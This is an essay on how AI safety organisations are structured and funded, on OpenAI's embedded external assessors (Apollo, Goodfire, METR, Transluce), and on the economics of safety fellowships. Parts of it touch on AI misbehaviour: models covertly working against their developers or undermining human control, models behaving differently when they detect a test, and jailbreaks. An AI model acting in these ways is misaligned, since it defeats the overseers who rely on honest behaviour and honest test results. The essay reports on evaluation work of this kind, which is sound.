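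The conversion has not made Apollo's other research noticeably more commercial so far. In May, the scheming team said its first priority had shifted from testing current models to understanding how scheming might arise in future ones. AI developers pay for tests of current models, so a company that simply followed its customers would more likely have shifted the other way. In December, Apollo published a study of why some traits become more common as a model trains. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* also shows that in February, two weeks after the announcement, the company declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. But all this happened in the first year, when the seed money was new, and the pressure Hobbhahn described is likely to be greater when Apollo next needs investors.

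### Luthien's quicker route

Luthien, founded by Jai Dhyani and Scott Wofford, had more urgent reasons to become a company. It had joined Seldon Lab, an accelerator for AI safety startups that accepts only for-profit companies, and was still waiting for the IRS to approve its tax-deductible status. The founders said grantmakers moved too slowly for the market they hoped to influence, because businesses were adopting coding agents so quickly. They don't mention a long search for large donors like Apollo's, or say how much money they needed.

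Luthien settled with each of its existing funders individually. Luthien says it needed no valuation because the founders had assigned their intellectual property directly to the new company when they set it up. This is simpler than Apollo's purchase, but it works only if the nonprofit never owned the property. If the founders had written software as the nonprofit's employees, for example, the nonprofit might have owned it, and the rule about a fair price would have applied to them too.

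Luthien's charter provides for a mission director, to be elected by an outside body called a Mission Guardian Entity. The founders compare this with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic says it expects the trust to focus on extreme events and long-range questions and to leave ordinary business decisions alone. Luthien has postponed appointing its mission director and has not set a deadline. In the meantime, both founders have signed pledges to uphold the mission.

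They also have shares with seven votes each. Suppose that every other share has one vote, and that the founders own a fraction *f* of all the shares and always vote together. They have a majority as long as

7*f* > 1 − *f*, or *f* > 1/8.

They would need at least 13 of every 100 shares to keep a majority of the votes. With 13 they would have 91 votes against 87, and with 12 they would have 84 against 88. If they start with all the shares and each funding round reduces their stake by a fifth, they would lose their majority in the tenth round. With ordinary shares, they would lose it in the fourth.

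Luthien describes these shares as protecting its mission through the early funding rounds. They should make it hard for investors to replace the board, although investors can still negotiate vetoes. But the founders can use their votes to protect any decision they make, including a profitable move into work unrelated to safety. Connor Leahy and his co-founders had similar control at Conjecture, and it did not help them find customers.

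The extra votes also give the founders much less control if they disagree. If each owned 20 percent of the shares and they voted against each other, their 140 votes each would cancel out, and the other shareholders' 60 votes would decide the matter.

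## Nonprofit research organisations, and how they compare with companies as outside assessors

Apollo and Luthien became companies shortly before grants for AI safety grew much larger. In July 2026 Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before, announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The same grantmaker had given Apollo about $3.7 million in two grants. In September LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit, announced 300 million Canadian dollars from two governments. These sums weaken the claim that a safety organisation has to become a business to grow. They don't show whether companies or nonprofits are better at assessing an AI developer's models. OpenAI provided some evidence on that in November, when it admitted two companies and two nonprofits as outside assessors.

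### What grants pay for now

According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. Resolution runs experiments and works on the theory of alignment, where AI systems do part of the reasoning. It will buy computing for both but plans no large training runs. A small part of the base will go to other researchers and to shared services that Resolution depends on. Resolution promises to pay well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, though it can't match the shares that a leading AI developer gives its staff.

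How long the money lasts depends on how fast Resolution grows. If each employee cost $750,000 a year, including computing, the base would support 48 people for three years. The conditional part would support the same team for another 17 months, although Resolution would more likely spend it on a bigger team.

Large grants are still unusual. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, as calling the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The Alignment Project, a programme of the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes much smaller grants. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the programme's total funding at £27 million. If all of it went to those 60 projects, they would get an average of £450,000 each, enough for a small team for a year or two. Some of the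 money comes from OpenAI, an AI developer, whose *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* commits $7.5 million to the programme.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, founded LawZero in June 2025 to build "Scientist AI", a system meant to monitor and restrain AI agents. LawZero's money comes from the governments of Canada and Germany. The technology news site BetaKit reported that LawZero will use the money to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up computing infrastructure in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

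LawZero says it chose the nonprofit form so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures". A nonprofit has no shareholders to press for a profitable sale, but the form offers much less protection from the two governments that fund LawZero. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, praised LawZero for strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity", and a government with that aim will probably care where LawZero puts its computers and whom it hires. Either government could influence the researchers without telling them what to study, because LawZero will presumably need more money one day. Having two government funders helps a little, since LawZero could resist one and still have the other's money.

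### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Resolution's only funder is Coefficient Giving. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has results, but until then its plans depend on Coefficient Giving's continued support. Many safety researchers were in a similar position in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund attached to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, became one of the field's largest donors within months.

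The fund opened in February 2022 and said that by September it had committed about $160 million, as much as Resolution's whole grant. In early November, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. The fund's team resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

Some grantees never received money they had already planned to spend. Others had been paid but had to worry that the bankruptcy estate would demand the money back for FTX's creditors. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluations team later became METR, decided to return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money rightly belonged to the exchange's customers or creditors. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply to it for funding, which rescued some projects but left the field even more dependent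 on a single funder.

FTX had also bought about $500 million of shares in Anthropic. Anthropic kept the money, and the bankruptcy estate sold the shares to other investors in 2024 for more than $1.3 billion. Anthropic was safer than the grantees because FTX had already paid in full, while many of the grants were promises of later payments. A company counting on FTX for its next funding round, as Conjecture may have been, did not have this protection.

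More funders would reduce an organisation's risk of losing all its funding at once, but not necessarily its risk of losing a large share. Suppose any funder has a 10 percent chance of withdrawing in a given year. An organisation with one funder then has a 10 percent chance of losing everything. With three equal funders who decide independently, that chance falls to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, but the chance of losing at least a third of the budget rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent.

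Independence may be the hardest part to achieve. Resolution expects that much new philanthropic money could come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. Both fortunes depend on the price of AI shares, so they could shrink at the same time. These donors would also have a financial interest in developers that some nonprofits are supposed to judge.

### Can nonprofits reach scale?

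When Apollo became a company, it said it would struggle to meet the demand for its work at scale as a nonprofit. That fairly reflected its own experience with grants, but it no longer holds as a general rule. Resolution's grant is larger than any of Goodfire's funding rounds, and Resolution gave up no shares to get it. The grant would also easily cover the $10 million for computing at the lower end of Hobbhahn's estimate.

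The objection that grants are slow, which helped put the founders of Conjecture and Luthien off them, has also become weaker. Resolution says Coefficient Giving confirmed its grant only six weeks after their first conversation.

However, an ordinary nonprofit is unlikely to raise as much as Resolution or LawZero. Bengio is among the most famous AI researchers in the world, and by Berger's description, Resolution's grant is an exception. A competent but little-known group of ten people is more likely to get a grant like the Alignment Project's. Venture capital is distributed just as unevenly, so the fair comparison is between the best-funded nonprofits and the best-funded companies, and the funding gap between those has narrowed a great deal.

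A company still has an advantage when growth means building a product such as Apollo's Watcher. For research, the argument for becoming a company is now more about having a second source of money than about how much money is available.

### Two companies and two nonprofits inside OpenAI

Outside assessors used to see most models late in development. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has given independent groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, and it arranged outside tests of GPT-5 in areas including scheming, cyberattacks and laboratory planning. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model can do harm inside the developer's systems long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which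 nobody can examine by testing the model alone. Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, matching a pledge by Anthropic. Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted time to fix any problems before an assessor published them. Such a delay is reasonable for an exploitable security flaw, but less so for a finding that is only embarrassing.

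OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the assessors on 16 November. They were Apollo, Goodfire and two nonprofits: METR, which is best known for measuring how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, and Transluce, a laboratory that studies how AI models behave.

Apollo Research described its assignment in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce published detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of METR's and Goodfire's work and some of Apollo's rules on disclosure.

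| | Apollo Research (company) | Goodfire (company) | METR (nonprofit) | Transluce (nonprofit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Check whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Use its interpretability platform to monitor training, find faults and improve alignment | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including cases OpenAI missed | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
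| Duration | Four months, with six people | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks from early December; about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Payment | Usually charges the market rate; terms of this pilot unclear | Unclear | Says it took none from developers for earlier evaluations; terms of this pilot unclear | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Refuses payment tied to results and investment from organisations it evaluates | OpenAI's rules on disclosure and cooling-off periods | OpenAI's rules on disclosure and cooling-off periods | OpenAI screens the staff for conflicts; Transluce has its own independence policy |
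| Publication | Two public reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Will publish findings as the work progresses | May publish findings; detailed limits unclear | Controls its own report, but OpenAI may ask for redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
| Main audience | The public | OpenAI's researchers | The public and OpenAI | The public and OpenAI; a board committee gets the full version |

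Apollo has the broadest task. It will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether demanding tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened when OpenAI used the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says OpenAI agreed to provide materials including relevant code and data, training results and partly trained models. Six people working for four months make about 500 person-days. By comparison, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site, or 18 person-days, when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or incomplete.

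METR may choose its own priorities, but only within one training run. In October it had proposed a much wider survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. The two organisations have provisionally agreed to another assessment, this time of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet decided what it will cover.

Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests rather than investigate its models generally. This is useful because OpenAI relies on those tests to argue that a model is safe. Transluce's staff can read several models' raw chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

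Goodfire's task differs from the others because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work, and that seems right. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an organisation that helps improve a training run is in a weak position to tell the public whether the run was safe.

### The argument over access

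Critics said straight away that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed also called the terms a retreat from the promise. Their inside knowledge of the company makes their views worth attention, though they also had a dispute with it. Mother Jones was similarly critical, and disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

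OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

The dispute with Apollo became public in the first days of December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo had also called the pilot an ambitious first step when announcing it. The two statements are compatible, since a first step can be worth taking without supporting a firm conclusion.

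Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI originally intended to give. He was disappointed that someone would try to influence the decision in public while talks continued. Chen said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, as well as transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more (Infobae, *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría*, 2026). OpenAI did not specify what was inaccurate in Meinke's statement. Neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused.

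Part of the disagreement may be about timing. Apollo planned to work in two stages and to devote its first report to the incentives that training creates. Chen spoke of initial access, so he may have had the first stage in mind, while Meinke was judging what Apollo would need for all four questions. That is only a guess, but the difference matters. Records from part of one training run could help show whether training rewarded deception, but not whether models had behaved well during months of internal use.

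Researchers at Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would still be informative if it explained what was missing, and Apollo negotiated the right to explain this. If OpenAI removes evidence, Apollo can describe how this affected its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something it cannot establish independently, Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Too many refusals will hurt a company that wants outsiders to believe its safety claims, but only if readers notice them.

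### What legal form explains

Most of the restrictions have little to do with whether an assessor is a company or a nonprofit. OpenAI limits the staff and information available to both Apollo, a company, and Transluce, a nonprofit. METR, also a nonprofit, got a narrower task than it wanted. Transluce is not allowed to publish results on internal-only models, while Apollo has a fairly strong right to publish unfavourable findings.

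Four assessors are also too few for any pattern to mean much. Suppose exactly two of them share some feature, such as a right to publish or a long assignment. There are six possible pairs, and in two of them both members have the same legal form. Even a feature unrelated to legal form would therefore have a one in three chance of matching it exactly.

An assessor's legal form affects who can acquire a stake in it. OpenAI could explore buying Goodfire, but not the nonprofits METR or Transluce. Anthropic became a shareholder in Goodfire, which it could not have done with either nonprofit. A company can choose to avoid part of this problem, as Apollo does by banning investment from developers it evaluates, though Apollo's product still gives it a commercial interest in the results.

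It also affects who can afford to work without a fee. Transluce can decline OpenAI's money because other people pay its staff. Apollo could do the same for one assignment, but if it did so regularly, its investors or donors would have to cover the lost fees. The payment may be less dangerous than its conditions. Stan Ventures, a marketing firm that summarised OpenAI's earlier rules for outside testers, reports that OpenAI compensated testers with money or subsidised computing and never tied the amount to the results.

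Any assessor, nonprofit or company, can also end up judging its own advice. Apollo Research said in May that it publishes its monitoring research partly to help AI developers improve their own monitors. It must now judge whether OpenAI's monitors would catch a model working against its developers. METR has a milder version of the problem, since it recently helped OpenAI look for weaknesses in the same monitors. Accountants have long treated this as a threat to independence, because auditors are reluctant to find fault with something they helped build.

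Apollo publicly criticised OpenAI, one of the world's largest AI developers, about three weeks after the programme began. This suggests that a company will sometimes speak out even when doing so could harm a customer relationship. But Apollo had a commercial reason to speak, because assessments are worth little if the assessor is known for being too easily satisfied. A firm with less public standing, or one that depended on OpenAI for most of its revenue, might have kept quiet.

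All four assessors need OpenAI's permission to continue. Transluce hopes for broader access in 2027, and METR is still negotiating its second assessment. Access brings publications, reputation and future grants, so even an assessor that takes no money from the company it assesses has something to lose by displeasing it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment on pollution audits shows how much it can matter who chooses and pays an auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required certain polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the next contract.

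The economists worked with the regulator for two years and studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, the economists assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

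Auditors under the old system often filed false reports. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, which includes soot and dust, when 59 percent actually did. Their readings tended to cluster just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Pollution fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the plants that polluted most.

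Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the plant was not choosing and paying them, even though their legal form was the same and their staff presumably much the same. This suggests that turning every AI assessor into a nonprofit would leave much of the problem unsolved if developers still chose them.

The new system in the Gujarat experiment combined random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and, later, a bonus for accuracy, so nobody can tell how much any one change improved the auditors' honesty. This limits what anyone can infer from Transluce's refusal of payment, which removes only the fee. OpenAI still chose Transluce, approves its staff and decides whether it gets more access.

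The Gujarat figures don't carry over to AI. Auditors there often sold cheap paperwork to factories that wanted a favourable number. Nobody has shown that Apollo, Goodfire, METR or Transluce has ever falsified a result, and their researchers would suffer badly if caught doing so. A more plausible danger is that an assessor agrees to a narrow question, words its doubts gently or leaves a promising line of inquiry until the next visit. These choices are much harder to detect than a false dust reading.

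Repeating the measurements is harder too. An engineer can put an instrument in the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. AI researchers have no agreed unit for scheming and no legal limit to compare it with, and two careful teams could reach different conclusions from the same records. They can still repeat the parts that are well defined, such as whether a test was run as described or whether a set of transcripts contains the behaviour reported. If a second team repeated a random fifth of an assessor's checks, and the assessor had shaded ten results, the chance of repeating at least one of those ten would be

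1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

The second team would need the same access as the first. Developers might resist that, but Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that many of its proposals already follow auditing practice in other high-stakes industries.

Random assignment also requires many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke, but very few groups can examine a frontier model, and they have different skills. Assigning Goodfire to review test design and Transluce to study a model's internal activity would waste both groups' skills. A common fund would be easier to arrange. Developers could pay into it according to their size, and an independent body could choose and pay a suitable assessor for each task. Companies and nonprofits could both apply.

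Gujarat also had a regulator that could demand an audit and punish a factory for what the auditor found. The reforms there gave auditors better reasons to tell the truth, but they relied on an existing law that gave auditors access to factories. OpenAI's programme is voluntary, as is the White House agreement that OpenAI says it fulfils. OpenAI could at present refuse to admit an assessor it disliked, even one sent by an independent body.

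## Internships and fellowships: who pays to train new safety researchers

Few groups can examine a frontier model, partly because few people have learned how. Many newcomers to the field now start with a fellowship, which is a paid, fixed-term research placement with a supervisor. Fellowships are usually longer and more independent than internships. Fellows often have no obligation to work for the organisation that paid for their training, which makes training harder to finance than research.

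Conjecture ran a programme called Refine in 2022. Goodfire (2025) announced a fellowship at its San Francisco office. Anthropic, a large developer rather than a small safety company, has taken fellows since early 2025. MATS, a nonprofit, places its fellows with mentors from many organisations, mostly in Berkeley and London. The MATS application numbers come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the nonprofit's records. The other figures come from the organisations themselves.

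| | Refine | Goodfire | Anthropic Fellows | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three months, 2022 | Three months, full time, from autumn 2025 | Four months | Twelve weeks, from January 2027 |
| Pay | About $3,000 a month after tax, plus housing and travel | "Competitive"; amount unclear | $3,850 a week | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel |
| Computing | Unclear | All necessary costs | About $15,000 a month | Up to $8,000 a month, or $16,000 on technical tracks |
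| Supervision | The organiser, with feedback from other researchers | One senior researcher per fellow | Anthropic researchers | A mentor for at least an hour a week, and usually a research manager |
| Places | Five; applicants unclear | "Several"; applicants unclear | More than 200 so far; applicants unclear | About 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants in summer 2026 |
| Result of the work | The fellow's own ideas; about 25 forum posts in all | A paper, a product or infrastructure | Normally a public paper | A research project, presented at a symposium |
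| Afterwards (self-reported) | None of the five met the programme's target | Unclear | Over 35 percent joined Anthropic | 75 percent of pre-2026 alumni work in the field |

It is unclear who owns the code and data that fellows leave behind in any of the four.

### Refine's score of zero out of five

Refine's organiser wanted to train people to start new lines of theoretical alignment research instead of joining existing ones. The fellows spent the first month studying the field's main approaches and the assumptions behind them. They had the other two months to develop their own ideas, test them and discard the bad ones. They did not have to work on Conjecture's research or stay involved with the company afterwards.

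In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), the organiser scored the programme zero out of five. Two fellows were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established work. One was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one needed more study first. All five said Refine had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise.

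The organiser blamed part of this on recruitment. Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups whose readers already thought alike, so it was never going to attract a linguist or a sociologist. Most of the fellows scored well on the traits that independent researchers need, such as a tolerance for insecurity, but each had at least one trait to improve. The organiser also thought the fellows should have spent more of the early weeks looking for flaws in existing theories.

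Four of Refine's five participants were working on alignment or on building up the field, so a programme with a looser target could have claimed success with a placement rate of 80 percent. Refine's zero may therefore not be directly comparable with the percentages that other programmes advertise.

Refine had no second cohort. The organiser had come to doubt the aim of training others to find a plan for alignment, because it puts off the work of finding one. MATS was already training researchers on a larger scale, with 31 fellows and seven mentors in its summer 2022 programme. The organiser decided the time would be better spent on Conjecture's own research.

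### Goodfire's fellows and Anthropic's

Goodfire has advertised two different placements under the same name. For the three-month fellowship in autumn 2025, it wanted early- to mid-career people with strong machine learning backgrounds who could run a project largely on their own. It particularly sought good engineers who wanted to move into interpretability, and said it might offer exceptional fellows a permanent job.

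The other placement, in Goodfire's *Research Fellow (All Teams)*, lasted one or two months at a minimum of 20 hours a week. Fellows used an established method to carry out a project that Goodfire assigned, and helped write a blog post about it. Goodfire described the fellowship as a pathway to a full-time job and strongly preferred people who could start immediately afterwards. At the minimum weekly hours, the fellowship took between 80 and 180 hours, compared with 480 for a twelve-week MATS programme. It is closer to a long job trial than to research training, although someone can still learn a lot from a trial with a mentor.

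At Anthropic, researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with a mentor. In its advert for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic said fellows would mainly use openly available models and public interfaces. This makes the work easier to publish and lets fellows continue it elsewhere. The results include an open-source tool for tracing how a model reaches an answer, and a study in which one model passed on its preferences to another through seemingly unrelated sequences of numbers.

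In the same advert, Anthropic said that over 80 percent of earlier fellows had produced papers. In its call for applications to a January cohort, Anthropic says that over 65 percent of fellows have published work. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because publishing a paper is harder than producing one and some of the newer fellows may not have had time to publish.

A stipend of $3,850 a week equals about $200,000 a year, which is within the range AE Studio advertises for permanent alignment researchers. MATS pays $19,200 for twelve weeks, or $1,600 a week, but it also provides free housing in Berkeley or London, which makes up part of the difference.

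MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for its winter 2023–24 programme, on the advice of its alumni. It paid about $31 an hour in summer 2026, and the new rate brings the stipend back to $40. Competition from better-paid fellowships may have contributed to the rise, but that is a guess.

### Why an employer would pay for someone else's skills

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Human Capital* (1964) that firms in a competitive labour market will not pay to teach skills that other firms also value. Once a worker has such a skill, other firms will offer a wage that reflects it. The firm that did the training must match the offer or lose the worker, and either way it earns nothing on the training. The worker therefore has to pay, by accepting a low wage while learning. A firm has more reason to pay for training that is useful only there, because no competitor will bid for it.

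All four programmes pay their fellows, although on Becker's reasoning trainees should pay the firm when their training costs more than their work is worth. For example, if a trainee's work over three months is worth $20,000 to the firm, and supervision and computing cost $25,000, the trainee should pay the firm $5,000. Universities charge for master's degrees on much the same basis.

Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explained why firms sometimes pay after all in *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998) and *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (1999). They started from German apprenticeships, where employers bear much of the cost of teaching skills that workers can use elsewhere. What matters is the difference between the value of a worker's output and the wage:

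profit from a worker with skill *s* = *f*(*s*) − *w*(*s*)

Here *f* is the value of what the worker produces, and *w* is the wage the firm must pay to keep them. In Becker's market, training raises both by the same amount, so it adds nothing to profit. If training instead raises *f* by $50,000 a year and *w* by only $30,000, the firm gains $20,000 for every year the worker stays and recovers a $40,000 training cost in two years.

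Wages can lag behind output for several reasons. Changing jobs takes time and effort, and there may be few other employers. The firm also knows how good its own trainees are, while outsiders have to guess. If outsiders suspect that the firm let its weaker trainees go, they will offer less to everyone who leaves.

Much of what a safety fellow learns is general skill in Becker's sense, meaning that it is also useful to other employers. Someone who learns to train probes at Goodfire can use that skill at Google. Large developers can also pay more than a small company, and people worried about AI risk can keep working on it by joining a developer's safety team. A small company has an advantage mainly with trainees who refuse to work for a developer or who want to do work that only that company does.

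Private knowledge about trainees is probably worth more. According to *MATS fellow selection*, information in applications explains at most about 25 percent of the variation in how mentors later rate fellows, but the analysis gives 34 percent for one cohort. Even the higher figure leaves most of the variation unexplained. A standard coding test helped predict whom MATS admitted, but not how well mentors rated them afterwards. Mentors rated only people who had been admitted, so the test might still have been useful for screening out weak applicants. If applications predict so little, an employer learns a great deal by working with someone for three months.

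Publishing a fellow's work reduces the company's advantage in hiring them. A good paper shows other employers that its author can do research, while the ability of a fellow who has improved internal software is known mainly to the company. This gives the company a financial reason to prefer unpublished work even when it has no secrets to protect. A Goodfire fellow may find it easier to get a job at Goodfire than anywhere else, though nothing suggests that Goodfire chose its terms to gain this advantage.

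### The arithmetic of a placement

Suppose a placement costs $60,000 in stipend, computing and supervision. The company hires one trainee in four, and each hire saves it $120,000 in recruitment costs, early training and hiring mistakes. The average saving per placement is

120,000 / 4 = 30,000 dollars,

which is half the cost. The other $30,000 has to come from the value of the trainee's work or from a grant. Without either, the company would have to hire every second trainee to break even. And if half of the people it hires leave for a larger developer before the company has benefited, it recovers only $15,000 per placement.

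Anthropic's programme costs more. At the stipend advertised for mid-2026, a four-month placement costs about $127,000, made up of $67,000 in pay and $60,000 in computing, not counting mentors' time. If 35 percent of fellows join the company, each hire would have to save it about $362,000 to cover the cost of the placements. That seems a lot for recruitment alone, even at a company that competes for some of the best-paid engineers in the world. But the fellows' research is also valuable to Anthropic. The company says that one fellow's method for blocking new kinds of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) became a key part of the protections on its more capable models.

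A company with 30 employees has fewer ways to use a good result than a larger company does, and it has to pay for placements before they save it any money. Ten placements at $60,000 each would take 12% of a $5 million annual budget.

Conjecture had almost no way to recover what it spent on the Refine fellowship. The fellows owed the company no research, and the organiser's account of where they went afterwards does not mention anyone joining Conjecture. The stipends totalled only about $45,000. Supervising the fellows was more of a burden, and the organiser gave it up to do research.

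MATS offers small companies a cheaper way to find recruits. It lists Apollo and Goodfire among the organisations that supply its mentors. MATS pays for each fellow's stipend, computing and housing, while the company contributes a researcher's time. If that time is worth $10,000 per fellow and a hire still saves $120,000, the company breaks even by hiring one in twelve of the fellows it mentors.

Grants make this possible. A grantmaker who wants more safety researchers does not mind which organisation hires them, so Becker's problem largely disappears. But the grantmaker then pays for training that wealthy employers could afford to fund. One of the largest MATS groups begins with a session where Anthropic researchers and others pitch projects, and MATS says its fellows often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. Part of the grant money in effect subsidises recruitment by large developers,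 though their researchers' unpaid hours offset some of it.

Those hours may limit the number of fellows more than money does. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two directors, calls mentors rather than fellows its main client. Mentors volunteer and choose whom they work with, and he thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. MATS has added mentors much faster than fellows, going from seven mentors for 31 fellows in 2022 to 100 for 120 in summer 2026.

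### Training founders in return for shares

Seldon Lab, the accelerator that Luthien joined, trains people to start companies. It planned a second group of five to ten teams in San Francisco from January to April 2026, all working on AI security, ways to check that AI systems are safe, or related infrastructure. Seldon's *Developing the Future of AI Safety Acceleration* says the accelerator offers startups seed money and introductions to investors and mentors who share their aims.

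An accelerator can avoid the problem Becker described because it normally takes shares in the companies it helps, so it benefits if the founders do well after they leave. An employer cannot take a similar stake in a former intern's career. Suppose an accelerator invests $100,000 in each of eight companies for 5 percent of the shares. If seven fail and the eighth sells for $20 million, the accelerator receives $1 million, which is more than the $800,000 it invested, ignoring dilution and the cost of running the programme.

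Seldon is a public benefit corporation whose investors fund it through Manifund, a charitable funding platform. Their contract later converts into shares, and any returns go to their Manifund balances. Because the money stays on a charitable platform, these investors may be willing to wait longer for returns than ordinary venture capitalists, but Seldon still gains most from companies that can grow large. A founder whose idea would suit a research group of ten may get better advice elsewhere.

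### Selection or training?

The share of MATS alumni working in AI safety, 75 percent, doesn't measure how much MATS contributed to their careers. In summer 2026, MATS offered places to about one in eighteen applicants. People selected this way were already able and interested, and many would have found safety jobs without the program.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examines how 17 of these programmes, including MATS and the Anthropic Fellows, measure their results. None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot, the training organisation where Landes works, says that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define the term. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any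 of the programmes.

Without a comparison to equally good applicants who missed out, a fellowship's cost per new researcher can look far too low. Suppose 120 fellows cost $60,000 each, or $7.2 million in total, and 90 of them later work in the field, which comes to $80,000 per researcher. If 60 percent of the equally good applicants who missed out also found such work, then 72 of the 120 fellows would probably have done so without the programme. The programme therefore added only 18 researchers, at $400,000 each, five times the first figure. The cost per additional researcher is higher still if employers would otherwise have filled any of those 18 jobs with somebody just as good.

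MATS has asked its fellows what they might have done instead. In the winter 2023–24 group, 24 percent said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, 13 percent said they might have done it with one, and 21 percent said they might have worked at a technology company outside the field. In a separate survey, 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Becker would have expected some trainees to accept this, but the answer also suggests that many were committed before they arrived. The stipend probably matters more to people who have no savings.

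Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety work sooner. It picks the strongest applicants, so it does not expect that all of them would have failed without it. In MATS's earlier alumni survey, 78 percent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Another 10 percent said it had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent by one to six months. These effects would be valuable, but they are the fellows' own estimates, and fewer than half of the alumni responded.

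A later survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them. *Where do MATS alumni go*, an analysis from the same unsigned series, reports that 32 respondents named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The author concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skills. This is reasonable because the last three answers received 75 mentions together, though skills were the most common single answer. Résumés and references help a fellow get hired ahead of someone else, which benefits the field only if employers choose better people as a result. They may well do so, since they can learn so little from an application.

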